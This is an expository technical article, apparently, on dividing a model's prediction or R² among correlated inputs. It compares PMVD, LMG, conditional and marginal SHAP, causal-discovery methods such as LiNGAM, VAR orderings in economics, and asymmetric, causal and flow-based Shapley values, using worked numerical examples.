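Barry Feldman thought that an input with a zero coefficient is spurious and should get nothing, a requirement called the exclusion criterion. In 2005 he proposed a measure that satisfies it, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). PMVD averages the same sequential gains as LMG, but the weight of each ordering depends on the data.

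The weight of an ordering depends on how much of the explainable variance is still missing after each input except the last is added. It is the reciprocal of the product of these amounts, rescaled so that the weights of all the orderings sum to 1. Orderings that put strong inputs early get most of the weight.

In the example with coefficients of 1 and 2, an analyst who starts with x₁ still has 3 units to explain, and one who starts with x₂ has 0.75. The reciprocals are 1/3 and 4/3, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

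| | LMG | PMVD |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on x₁ first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight on x₂ first | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of x₁ | 2.375 | 1.4 |
| Share of x₂ | 4.625 | 5.6 |

As the coefficient of x₁ shrinks towards zero, x₁ explains less and less beyond what x₂ explains alone. The weight on the ordering that puts x₂ first approaches 1, and the share of x₁ approaches zero.

With more inputs, the weights can become very uneven. For three correlated inputs with coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3, Grömping calculates that PMVD gives 83% of the weight to one of the six orderings.

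Feldman (2007), in *A Theory of Attribution*, interprets an ordering's weight as the probability that it ranks the inputs correctly by importance. An input's share of the total is then its probability of being the most important, which is 1.4/7 = 0.2 for x₁. He also proves that only the equal weights and the PMVD weights meet three conditions: the weights do not depend on the inputs' labels, their formula is a sum or product of one term per step, and adding an input that has no joint effects with the others does not change the relative weights of the others' orderings. Adding exclusion as a fourth condition leaves only PMVD. Requiring instead that every input with a positive gain in some ordering get some credit leaves only LMG.

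### Is exclusion a reasonable requirement?

Feldman replied to Grömping's point about indirect effects that an analyst who believes x₁ acts through x₂ can calculate the indirect share by multiplying the R² values of the two steps. In the two-input example, x₁ explains 25% of x₂ and x₂ explains all of the prediction, so the indirect share is 25%, or 1 of the 4 units. This is a better answer than LMG's 0.5, but the analyst has to know which input affects the other.

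Feldman's reanalysis of a 1969 magazine survey shows how much the choice between LMG and PMVD can matter. He used seven inputs to predict how happily married 601 people in their first marriages said they were. Together, the inputs explained only 9% of the variation. LMG attributed 35% of that 9% to years married and 20% to age, while PMVD attributed 59% and 4%. When he left age out, the LMG share of years married rose to 51%, which he took as a sign that LMG is sensitive to which inputs are included.

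Age had a coefficient close to zero in this regression and a correlation of 0.78 with years married, so it is nearly redundant for predicting happiness. But people are born before they marry, so if either influences the other, age influences years married. Age would then be like the input in Grömping's diagram that has no direct effect but still deserves credit, and the 4% that PMVD gives it could be far too low as a measure of its causal importance.

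Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction but not for causal analysis. In her simulations, PMVD shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG shares when the inputs were positively correlated, which is also a practical reason to prefer LMG. The R package she describes in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* (2006) calculates six measures, of which she recommends these two, although a US patent prevented her from offering PMVD to American users.

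Engineers who study computer simulations have stronger reasons to want exclusion, because they know which inputs the program uses and often want to find those they can safely hold fixed. Herin and colleagues therefore extended Feldman's weighting to nonlinear simulations. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the example y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9. The share of x₃ is about 20% under the Shapley effect and 0.00005% under the extended PMVD measure. Cho and Joseph adapt the PMVD measure to noisy data by first selecting the inputs that help with prediction and then dividing the variance among only those.

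Exclusion is hard to apply when two inputs determine each other exactly, like the bank's incomes in pounds and pence. One could then write the formula using either input alone, so either coefficient could be zero. Owen and Prieur consider equal shares reasonable in such cases.

Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, predicts that statisticians will never agree on one way to divide R² among correlated inputs. She considers all such ways of dividing it too coarse for researchers who can use a structural equation model instead.

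### Counts and yes-or-no outcomes

Generalized linear models extend regression to outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no answers, for which R² has several competing replacements. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, propose averaging the gains in one of them, the Kullback–Leibler R²:

R²_KL = 1 − K(y, μ̂) / K(y, μ̂₀)

Here K measures the discrepancy between the data y and a model's fitted values, which are μ̂ for the model in question and μ̂₀ for a model with no inputs. In linear regression, the formula gives the ordinary R², so the shares are the LMG shares. For other outcomes, the formula generally doesn't measure variance, and the relation to SHAP variances no longer applies.

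Acemoglu and colleagues chose this measure because it never falls when an input is added, equals 0 with no inputs and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The value function behind SHAP can fall, since learning an input can lower the expected prediction, so SHAP values, unlike these shares, can be negative.

In a model of how often people visited a doctor, nine inputs gave an R²_KL of 0.221. The number of days on which illness had reduced a person's activity contributed 0.125, more than half the total. Under McFadden's R², a popular alternative, the same input contributed 0.088 out of 0.156. The proportion is the same, but McFadden's R² could not have exceeded 0.71 for these data, so the contributions look smaller than they should.

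Some software divides up the log-likelihood, which has no fixed upper limit, so an input's share can look substantial even when the input explains little. For car insurance customers who had made at least one claim, the researchers modelled the number of claims using thirteen inputs. Type of car got the largest share of the improvement in log-likelihood, 2.9 out of 9.6, but its share of R²_KL was only 0.01, out of 0.034 for all thirteen inputs.

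## The average over structural equation models and its assumptions

A conditional SHAP value is an equally weighted mean over n! recursive SEMs, one for each ordering π of the inputs, with arrows from each input to all the later ones:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ { E_π[f | do(P ∪ {i})] − E_π[f | do(P)] }, summed over all n! orderings π

Here P is the set of inputs ahead of i in π, do(P) means setting those inputs to the applicant's values, and E_π is the expected value in the SEM for π.

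The equation holds whatever the true causes are, because it only restates conditional expectations. But using the mean to learn about causes makes sense only if the SEMs in the average include the true one or something close to it, if they deserve equal weight, and if a mean of conflicting causal claims is useful.

The average also uses only one order of setting the inputs in each SEM, the SEM's own causal order. In the bank's first SEM, where income drives debt, this order gives +10 to income and 0 to debt. Setting debt first in the same SEM would give −30 to debt and +40 to income. Averaging over both orders in each of the bank's two SEMs, and then over the SEMs, would give +30 to income and −20 to debt, whereas conditional SHAP gives +20 and −10.

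### Two inputs and two directions

Rozenfeld derived the result for two inputs by starting from known causes. If x₁ causes x₂, he credits x₁ with everything its value reveals and x₂ with whatever remains:

φ₁ = v({1}) − v(∅)
φ₂ = v({1,2}) − v({1})

If x₂ causes x₁, the roles swap:

φ₁ = v({1,2}) − v({2})
φ₂ = v({2}) − v(∅)

In both cases v is the conditional value function. The mean of the two expressions for φ₁ is

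½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

which is the Shapley formula for two inputs.

To explain this result, Rozenfeld considers two inputs whose correlation comes entirely from a hidden common cause. Setting x₁ should then leave x₂ unchanged, but the conditional value function updates the expected value of x₂ as if x₁ caused x₂. If x₂ comes first in the ordering, the implied causal direction is reversed. For any number of inputs, he describes a conditional SHAP value as a "superposition of all possible pairwise causal connections, real or fantom".

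### Marginal SHAP has only one causal model

The average over structural equation models and its assumptions do not apply to marginal SHAP. For a linear prediction function, the marginal credit βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is the same in every ordering, so averaging does not change it. If the function contains interactions, the credits vary between orderings, but the causal model stays the same. Heskes and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values are the causal Shapley values of a single model, in which hidden common causes account for every correlation between inputs and no input affects another.

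People can use marginal SHAP without believing that model, because Janzing and colleagues' argument about typing a number into a field doesn't depend on it.

### One feedback model gives the same numbers

Heskes and colleagues also prove that conditional SHAP values are the causal Shapley values of a single model in which every correlation comes from inputs influencing each other. Their example is obesity and sleep apnoea, each of which can worsen the other. An analyst can therefore get the same values by averaging over n! models with one-way effects or from one model with two-way effects, and the values alone are no reason to prefer either reading.

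The feedback has to be of a particular kind, though. Each input keeps taking new values from its conditional distribution given the others, until the system settles down. Setting one input then changes the others exactly as observing it would. More familiar feedback equations don't behave like this. Suppose that

income ← a × debt + u₁
debt ← a × income + u₂

where the two errors are independent and have equal variances. A correlation of 0.5 between income and debt requires a to be about 0.27. Setting income 20 units higher then raises debt by about 5 units and the score by about 24 points. Observing an income 20 units higher still raises the expected debt by 10 and the expected score by 10.

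### Hidden common causes

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) notes that a direct effect, a hidden common cause and feedback can each explain the same association. The structural equation models in the SHAP average include only direct effects between the inputs, so the true model may not be among them.

Suppose family wealth, which the bank doesn't record, raises both income and debt, and neither affects the other:

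income ← 0.71 × wealth + u₁
debt ← 0.71 × wealth + u₂

If wealth has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.5, income and debt again have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Setting the applicant's income now adds 40 points and setting the debt subtracts 30, whichever the analyst sets first.

| What produces the correlation | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income drives debt | +10 | 0 |
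| Debt drives income | +30 | −20 |
| Wealth drives both | +40 | −30 |
| Conditional SHAP | +20 | −10 |

The credits in the third row lie outside the range of those in the first two, so no weighting of the two orderings could produce them.

The bank could fix this by recording wealth and making it an input. Two of the six orderings of wealth, income and debt put wealth first, and both give the correct SEM, with a coefficient of zero between income and debt. But this works only for common causes that somebody has measured.

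*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares the methods on simulated data with a known causal graph. Conditional SHAP was closer to the causal Shapley values than marginal SHAP was, but still differed from them significantly. It was closer partly because half the coalitions in that graph had the same value under conditioning and under intervention. For the other half, conditioning on an effect could change the expected value of its cause, and conditioning could not block back-door paths.

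### Should every ordering count equally?

The best argument for equal weights applies when the inputs are normally distributed. All n! SEMs then imply the same joint distribution and so fit the data equally well. If an analyst starts by giving every ordering the same probability, the probabilities stay equal however large the sample.

Patterns of conditional independence don't distinguish the orderings either. As Ni explains, two graphs without cycles imply the same conditional independences if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with arrows from two others that are not linked. A fully connected graph links every pair, so it has no unshielded colliders, and all n! such graphs belong to one equivalence class. According to *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (2026), a confidence set of causal models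 for normal data amounts to a set of such classes.

Some orderings may still give a simpler explanation than others. In the earlier chain, where X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, four of the six orderings give SEMs with two arrows, and the other two need three. Many methods for finding causes assume that variables are independent because an arrow is missing, not because two effects happen to cancel. An analyst who makes this assumption can drop the two orderings that need a third arrow.

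Even then, the average effect depends on whether the analyst counts orderings or graphs. Raising X₁ by one unit raises X₃ by one unit in the true chain but does not change it in the other two-arrow SEMs. Averaging over the four remaining orderings gives an effect of 1/4. Two of those orderings share a graph, so averaging over the three distinct graphs gives 1/3.

Three variables have 6 orderings but 25 possible graphs without cycles: one with no arrows, six with one arrow, twelve with two and six with three. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orderings and about 4 quintillion such graphs. For three variables, the SHAP average uses the six fully connected graphs and lets some of their coefficients be zero. If no correlation or partial correlation between the variables is zero, only these six graphs can reproduce the data exactly. In a finite sample, however, a graph with fewer arrows may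 fit almost as well, and an analyst who prefers simple models would give it more weight.

The equal weights are also hard to treat as probabilities, because they depend on how the bank lays out its records. With one column for income and one for debt, income comes first in half of the orderings. If the bank splits debt into mortgages and credit cards, income comes before both in only a third of them. The split doesn't change anyone's finances, so it would be strange if it made it less likely that income drives debt.

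Background knowledge can rule out many orderings without any statistics. For instance, an applicant's income and debt can't affect their age, so of the six orderings of these three inputs, only the two that start with age are plausible.

### Finding an order in non-normal data

The best-known way to find an ordering from non-normal data is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. It relies on the fact that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

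Suppose income is 1 unit above or below average, with equal probability, and debt equals income plus an error that is +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. There are four equally likely cases. The last two columns show the residual from regressing debt on income and the residual from regressing income on debt:

| Income | Error | Debt | Debt − income | Income − 0.5 × debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
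| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the correct direction, the residual is the coin toss, which is independent of income. In the wrong direction, the residual is 0 when debt is +2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when debt is 0. Least squares ensures that this residual is uncorrelated with debt, but its size still depends on debt. The data therefore suggest that income is the cause.

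This fails for normal errors, because residuals that are uncorrelated with the predictor are then also independent of it, whichever variable is regressed on the other. The method relies on a theorem, cited by Ni, that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be normal. With more than two variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals left after regressing the others on it. It puts that variable first, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats the search.

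Ni also describes a method for normal data that assumes all the error terms have the same variance. The variable with the smallest variance must then come first in a connected chain. But variance depends on the units, so changing a column from dollars to cents can change the conclusion.

LiNGAM makes strong assumptions of its own, including that the errors are non-normal and independent. *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (2026) says that non-normal errors are often plausible but that independent errors are harder to justify, and that LiNGAM can give incorrect causal conclusions when the errors are dependent. A hidden common cause can make them dependent.

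*Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) uses tests of independence to find every ordering that the data do not reject. For linear models, the tests can reject a great many wrong orderings when the errors are non-normal, but they have no power to do so when the errors are normal. In simulations with ten variables and 5,000 observations, roughly 2% of the orderings (about 70,000) were not rejected even when the errors were symmetric, which is a hard case for the method.

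They also analysed the daily returns of shares in twelve industries. The method kept about 10,600 of the 479 million possible orderings. Utilities came first in every ordering it kept, but much else varied among them.

*Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* shows that a single ordering can be hard to defend. Duong, Moneta and colleagues (2026) used LiNGAM to estimate how shocks spread among 51 listed European banks within a day. The shocks they recovered did not meet their criterion for independence, even after they adjusted for changing volatility, which removed much of the dependence. They also checked whether large losses at different banks followed the estimated directions, but other orderings gave comparable patterns.

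Conditional SHAP gives every ordering the same weight, even when tests like these reject nearly all of them. When the inputs are clearly not normally distributed, using equal weights may therefore discard real evidence about causes. But this evidence will seldom rule out all but one ordering, and it is of little use if a hidden common cause is likely.

### Averaging answers that disagree

Even if equal weights are right, the mean may not be a useful answer. Income's total effect is 0.5 in one of the bank's two SEMs and 2 in the other, so the mean is 1.25, which is wrong in both. An applicant who relies on the mean and raises their income by 20 units will expect 25 extra points but get either 10 or 40.

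Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in the industry data. Their single best ordering put manufacturing before chemicals, so chemicals could have no effect on manufacturing. When they allowed for the other surviving orderings, their 90% confidence interval for that effect had three parts: exactly 0, 0.27 to 0.41, and 0.98 to 1.09. A mean of effects from the three parts could easily fall between them, at a value the data don't support.

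The mean has the smallest expected squared error if the weights are the right probabilities. This is a reasonable defence of averaging total effects, which measure the same thing in each SEM. It is weaker for credits, because averaging them combines different interventions as well as different models. When income comes first, its credit of +10 is the effect of moving income from its average of 50 to 70. When debt comes first, income's credit of +30 is the effect of moving income from the expected 55 to 70, with debt held fixed.

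### Evidence from economics

Economists have long treated orderings of variables as causal models. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. The prediction errors are usually correlated, and economists often choose an ordering to separate them into shocks with distinct causes. They do this with the Cholesky decomposition, which also turns an ordering of SHAP's inputs into an SEM. When theory doesn't determine the ordering, many economists try several and compare the results.

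Trying only a few orderings can be misleading. In 2009 Diebold and Yilmaz proposed a spillover index of the links between international financial markets. The index depends on the ordering, and they checked it on a small number of random orderings because they thought it impossible to try them all. Klößner and Wagner (2014), in *Exploring All VAR Orderings for Calculating Spillovers?*, found a fast way to calculate the index's minimum and maximum over every ordering. The true range was up to three times as wide as the range from the random orderings.

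Trying every ordering may not be enough either. Kilian, Plante and Richter (2022), in *Macroeconomic Responses to Uncertainty Shocks*, examined studies of how economic uncertainty affects output. Researchers in this field often put uncertainty first in one analysis and last in another, then treat the two results as bounds on the true effect. Kilian and colleagues disproved this with a simple counterexample, in which w₁ and w₂ are independent shocks with a variance of 1:

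unexpected GDP growth = w₁ + 0.5 × w₂
unexpected uncertainty = −0.9 × w₁ + w₂

Here w₂ is the uncertainty shock, and its true immediate effect on growth is +0.5. If growth comes first in the ordering, the estimated effect is 0 by construction. If uncertainty comes first, the estimate is −0.30. The true effect is outside this range, and the mean of the two estimates, −0.15, has the wrong sign.

The estimates are wrong because each shock affects both variables. Shocks to growth lower uncertainty so strongly that growth and uncertainty are negatively correlated overall. An ordering that puts uncertainty first attributes the whole correlation to uncertainty, including the part that growth produced.

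Agreement between the orderings doesn't prove much either. If we change −0.9 to −0.5, unexpected growth and unexpected uncertainty are uncorrelated, and both orderings give an effect of 0, although the true effect is still +0.5. An economist might well report the 0 as a robust finding because the orderings agree.

Kilian and colleagues then tested the practice on a simulated economy. They used a textbook model of households and firms, added a risk of disasters that destroy 5% of the capital stock, and generated a million periods of data so that sampling error would hardly matter. In the first version, uncertainty had no shocks of its own and only reflected changes in technology and disaster risk. Both orderings still showed uncertainty shocks reducing output.

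The second version included real uncertainty shocks, which reduced output by 0.1% on impact. This time the true effect lay between the two estimates. In the third version, a different mix of shocks meant that higher uncertainty slightly increased output, but both orderings gave an estimated fall, which was nearly 0.6% when uncertainty came first.

In the published version, Kilian, Plante and Richter (2025) report simulation evidence that the problem can be solved with an instrumental variable, which shifts uncertainty and affects output only through uncertainty. Finding one requires knowledge about the economy that no ordering of the data provides.

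These results apply only partly to SHAP. A bank's score is calculated from the inputs, so within the model there is no feedback from the score to the inputs. But the inputs can affect one another in both directions, as growth and uncertainty do, and then none of the SEMs in the SHAP average is correct.

### Is conditional SHAP unsound?

Rozenfeld's criticism that conditional SHAP confuses correlation with causation is right when people read conditional values as effects on real applicants. If wealth drives both income and debt, conditional SHAP reduces the credit given to income as if income affected debt, which it doesn't. The criticism doesn't apply when people only want to know how the expected score changes as the bank learns more about an applicant, because that question involves no causal claim.

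Marginal SHAP has a similar problem if people read it in the same way. In the earlier table, the marginal credit of +40 for income is right if wealth drives both inputs, but 30 points too high if income drives debt. The conditional credit of +20 is 20 points too low in the first case and 10 too high in the second. Rozenfeld accepts much of this. He says both methods make implicit assumptions to replace missing causal information, and he expects any method that uses only a model and its data to have some such problem.

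Conditional SHAP can be defended as a summary for someone who doesn't know the causal order, much as Grömping defends LMG as a precaution. Heskes and colleagues offer a related defence, based on the theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios. But their scenarios are different orders of intervening in one causal model. Averaging over those orders is easier to justify than averaging over models that contradict each other.

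The appeal to ignorance is weak because conditional SHAP treats only some possibilities as unknown. It gives equal weight to both causal directions between income and debt and none to a hidden common cause. If all three explanations in the table had equal weight, income would get about +27 and debt about −17. An analyst who has ruled out hidden causes and feedback but knows nothing about the direction would be right to prefer +20 and −10. Few analysts are likely to be in that position, because someone who knows enough to rule out a hidden cause usually knows something about the direction too.

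### Reporting the spread

An analyst can avoid some of these difficulties by reporting the credits from different orderings beside their mean, as Gosiewska and Biecek suggest for revealing interactions. A reader who knows whether income drives debt or the reverse can then pick the right figure. The spread is even more informative when the inputs are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, income would get −8 if it came first and +24 if it came second. The SHAP value is the mean of these, +8, which doesn't show that the sign depends on the order.

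Economists already have an R package, *fastSOM* (Kloessner 2016), that calculates average, minimum and maximum spillovers across orderings. For SHAP, the analyst can again enumerate coalitions instead of orderings, so finding the exact range for one of ten inputs takes only 512 marginal contributions.

Interactions and correlations between inputs both add to the spread of credits across orderings, but marginal SHAP credits vary only because of interactions. If the conditional credits vary much more than the marginal ones, correlations are probably responsible, and the causal order is worth investigating.

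A narrow spread is less informative than a wide one. Suppose higher incomes lead people to borrow more, while heavy debts make it harder to keep a well-paid job:

debt ← 0.5 × income + u₂
income ← −0.5 × debt + u₁

If the errors are independent and have equal variances, the two effects cancel and income and debt are uncorrelated. Every ordering then gives income +40 and debt −30. But raising this applicant's income by 20 units would also raise their debt by 10, so the score would go up by only 10 points.

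## Using a known causal structure in place of the average

A bank that knows income drives debt has no reason to average over an SEM in which debt drives income. It can drop the orderings that put debt before income, or keep every ordering and calculate all the coalition values in one causal model. The two approaches can give the inputs different credit even when the bank is right about the causal structure.

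### Dropping orderings

Frye and colleagues replace the equal weights of the Shapley value with a weight w(π) for each ordering π:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orderings

Asymmetric Shapley values average v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) over only the orderings that put every known cause before its effects, with equal weight on each. As before, P is the set of inputs ahead of i in the ordering, and v is the conditional value function.

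If income drives debt, only one ordering is left, so income gets +10 and debt gets 0. Partial knowledge, such as the fact that income and debt can't affect age, removes only some of the orderings. Each ordering has its own SEM, so the average covers only the SEMs that are consistent with the bank's knowledge. A bank that knows nothing about the causes keeps all the orderings and gets the conditional SHAP values.

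Even a fully specified causal graph can allow several orderings, because inputs that don't affect each other can come in either order. But if the graph is right, the equations are linear and there are no hidden common causes, all these orderings give the true SEM. For a linear prediction function, they then also give the same credits, so there is no need to average over them. Each input's credit is its true total effect times its true error.

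Frye and colleagues also consider the reverse rule, which puts effects before their causes and so favours immediate causes over root causes. They use a variant of it to look for discrimination. Suppose a university considers it acceptable for gender to influence admissions through an applicant's choice of department, but not in any other way. If gender comes after department in every ordering, it gets credit only for what the department doesn't already account for.

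Weighting the orderings unequally means giving up the symmetry axiom, which Frye and colleagues think is often worthwhile. For example, if the bank's software calculates each applicant's age from their date of birth, the bank may prefer to give all the credit to the date of birth instead of splitting it between the two columns.

The main example in "Asymmetric Shapley Values" is a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight inputs, in any order within each group, which leaves one in 495 of the 479 million possible orderings. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small conditional SHAP value but the largest asymmetric value of all twelve inputs, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and because it now always comes before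 them, it gets the credit for the information it shares with them. To read this as an effect of sex, one must also assume that nothing else, such as the way the sample was selected, produced those correlations.

### Two meanings of an ordering

Heskes and colleagues keep all n! orderings and their equal weights, but they define the value function by intervention:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The analyst states one causal model and uses it for every coalition. The results are causal Shapley values.

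In conditional SHAP, each ordering corresponds to its own causal model, so reversing the ordering reverses the causal arrows. Causal Shapley values keep the arrows fixed, and an ordering is only the sequence in which someone sets the inputs. The table shows the difference for a bank that correctly states that income drives debt. Each pair of credits lists income first and debt second.

| Order | Model behind conditional SHAP | Conditional credits | Model behind causal Shapley values | Causal credits |
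|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | Income drives debt | +10, 0 | Income drives debt | +10, 0 |
| Debt, then income | Debt drives income | +30, −20 | Income drives debt | +40, −30 |
| Mean | | +20, −10 | | +25, −15 |

In the stated model, setting debt first doesn't change expected income, so debt gets the full −30 and income then gets the full +40.

Both rows of the causal average describe the same applicants. Raising this applicant's income by 20 adds 10 points if their debt changes in response, and 40 points if somebody has already set the debt to a fixed value. The mean, +25, is neither of these effects, so a causal Shapley value is not a total effect, even when the model is right. Heskes and colleagues use "total effect" for an input's credit within one ordering, which fits the usual meaning only if the input comes before everything it affects.

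Causal Shapley values satisfy the symmetry axiom, which requires that two inputs get equal credit if they always change the value function by the same amount.

### Four explanations of one correlation

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a linear model that ignores its first input:

f = βx₂

Both inputs have an average of 0, and the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Four causal structures could produce this correlation:

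- **Chain:** x₁ affects x₂. The season affects the temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals from the temperature.
- **Fork:** x₂ affects x₁. The season again affects the temperature, but the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- **Common cause:** a hidden variable affects both. A genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea, and the model predicts hours of sleep from the apnoea.
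- **Cycle:** each input affects the other, as when obesity and sleep apnoea make each other worse.

Once x₂ is known, x₁ adds nothing, so x₁ can get credit only in the ordering where it comes first. Its credit there is αβx₁ if the method lets x₁ change the expected value of x₂, and 0 if it doesn't. The final credit also depends on whether that ordering has a weight of 0, 1/2 or 1. This leaves three possible patterns:

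| Pattern | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | If α = 0.5, β = 2, x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx₂ | 0 and 6 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | 2 and 4 |
| Root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | 4 and 2 |

The next table shows which pattern each method gives. The method in the last row both uses interventions and drops the orderings that put effects before causes.

| Method | Chain | Fork | Common cause | Cycle |
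|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Conditional SHAP | Split | Split | Split | Split |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Root | Direct | Split | Split |
| Causal Shapley values | Split | Direct | Direct | Split |
| Asymmetric causal Shapley values | Root | Direct | Direct | Split |

Changing x₁ changes x₂ only in the chain and the cycle, so on a causal reading x₁ should get credit only in those two. Both causal methods satisfy this. Marginal and conditional SHAP can't, because each gives the same answer for all four structures. Asymmetric Shapley values fail in the common-cause structure. Neither input is a known cause of the other, so both orderings stay in the average, and the method treats the correlation as if the inputs affected each other.

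Knowing the causal structure of the chain doesn't settle whether to split the credit or give it to the root cause. Splitting fits the theory that people imagine several scenarios, but Heskes and colleagues also cite a theory that people blame the root cause when events have a clear order in time.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals on each day. Marginal SHAP explained both predictions similarly, mostly by temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley values mostly emphasized the season. Causal Shapley values gave substantial credit to both season and temperature, which Heskes and colleagues find the most natural explanation. That is plausible, but they did not test it on users,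 which they say should be done.

SHAP values can take causal structure into account without a complete causal graph. It is enough to put groups of inputs in causal order, for example the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather, and to specify whether the correlations within each group come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. That determines whether setting one input changes the others in its group.

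### An arrow with no strength

The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, the baseline is 1/2. Learning the first input leaves the expected output at 1/2, and learning the second determines the output. When the output is 1, whichever input comes second gets a credit of 1/2 and the other gets 0, so each input gets 1/4 on average over the two orderings.

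Suppose an analyst now adds an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero to the causal graph, leaving the data and the model unchanged. Causal Shapley values stay at (1/4, 1/4), but asymmetric values jump to (0, 1/2), because they use only the ordering with x₁ first. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in simulations with trained neural networks.

The jump in the credits depends on the interaction between the inputs. With a linear prediction function and uncorrelated inputs, every ordering gives the same credits, so dropping some orderings doesn't change them. When inputs interact, the credits can depend on whether an arrow has zero strength or is just very weak, which an analyst can't determine from any finite data set.

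*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* objects more generally that if a cause comes before its effects in every ordering, it never gets a share of what it produces jointly with them. In the XOR example, the output depends equally on both inputs, so a credit of 0 for x₁ looks wrong whether or not x₁ influences x₂.

### Crediting arrows instead of inputs

An input in a causal graph can affect the prediction both directly and through other inputs, and a single number per input combines these effects. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to each arrow in the graph instead of to each input. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery, and its only direct inputs are the use of a sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement. The season influences the rain and the use of the sprinkler, both of which wet the pavement.

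Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, even though changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit and the sprinkler none. Causal Shapley values divide the credit among the inputs, so an input can lose credit simply because the analyst has added variables it affects to the graph.

In Shapley Flow, each arrow carries the value of its cause to its effect. All the arrows start with baseline values, and the analyst switches them to the actual values one at a time, records how the prediction changes, and averages over the permitted sequences. If income drives debt, the bank's applicant gets these credits:

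| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Income → score | +40 |
| Income → debt | −30 |
| Debt → score | −30 |

The same 30 points appear twice, once on the arrow into debt and once on the arrow out of it. Adding up only the arrows that cross a single boundary avoids counting them twice. A boundary just before the score crosses the arrows worth +40 and −30, which are the marginal SHAP values. A boundary just after income crosses the two arrows leaving income, which sum to +10, its asymmetric value. Wang and colleagues therefore see part of the dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP as a disagreement about where the model begins. This works well for the bank, but the graph of a model with dozens of inputs may have hundreds of arrows, which makes it hard to read.

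Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, developed a related method called the recursive Shapley value. It starts with the variables that have no causes in the graph and follows their effects downwards. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give this example:

x₂ ← 2x₁
x₃ ← 3x₁
y ← 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃

If x₁ rises from 0 to 1, y rises by 10. The method attributes all 10 to x₁, then divides this among x₁'s outgoing arrows by calculating how much y would have changed if some of them had not passed on the change. The arrow directly to y gets 5, the arrow to x₂ gets 2 and the arrow to x₃ gets 3. The last two amounts then flow on to y, so the flow into every intermediate variable equals the flow out of it. Singal and Michailidis prove that in any linear SEM the method recovers the path coefficients of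 Wright's century-old path analysis, so averaging adds nothing to path analysis in the linear case.

The averaging matters when the equations are not linear. Suppose x₂ ← x₁ and y ← x₁x₂, and x₁ again rises from 0 to 1. The usual direct effect is the change in y when x₁ rises but x₂ is held at 0, which is 0. The usual indirect effect is the change in y when x₂ rises to 1 but x₁ is held at 0 in the equation for y, which is also 0. Yet y rises by 1 when both change. Shapley's rule gives each path 1/2, and these shares add up to the whole change but don't show that it comes from an interaction.

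*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs* proposes DAG-SHAP, which assigns credit to each arrow and then adds up the credit of the arrows leaving each input. An arrow into an input must come before the arrows out of it, but otherwise any order is allowed. For the bank, this gives +10 and 0, the same as asymmetric values.

In the paper's example, f = max(x₁, x₂), where x₂ equals x₁ plus an error, and both x₁ and the error are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the point (1, 2), the published credits for x₁ and x₂ are 3/2 and 1/2 under DAG-SHAP, and 3/4 and 5/4 under causal Shapley values. These figures mix two baselines, because they start from a prediction of 0 but let the error vary around its average of 1/2. Starting from the average prediction of 1, DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each input, and causal Shapley values give 1/4 and 3/4. The equal split makes sense because the prediction is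 always x₁ plus the error, and at this point both are 1/2 above their averages.

DAG-SHAP reduces the problem with zero-strength arrows but doesn't remove it. Adding such an arrow to the XOR example leaves three permitted sequences of arrows, and x₁ completes the pair in only one of them, so the credits change from (1/4, 1/4) to (1/6, 1/3).

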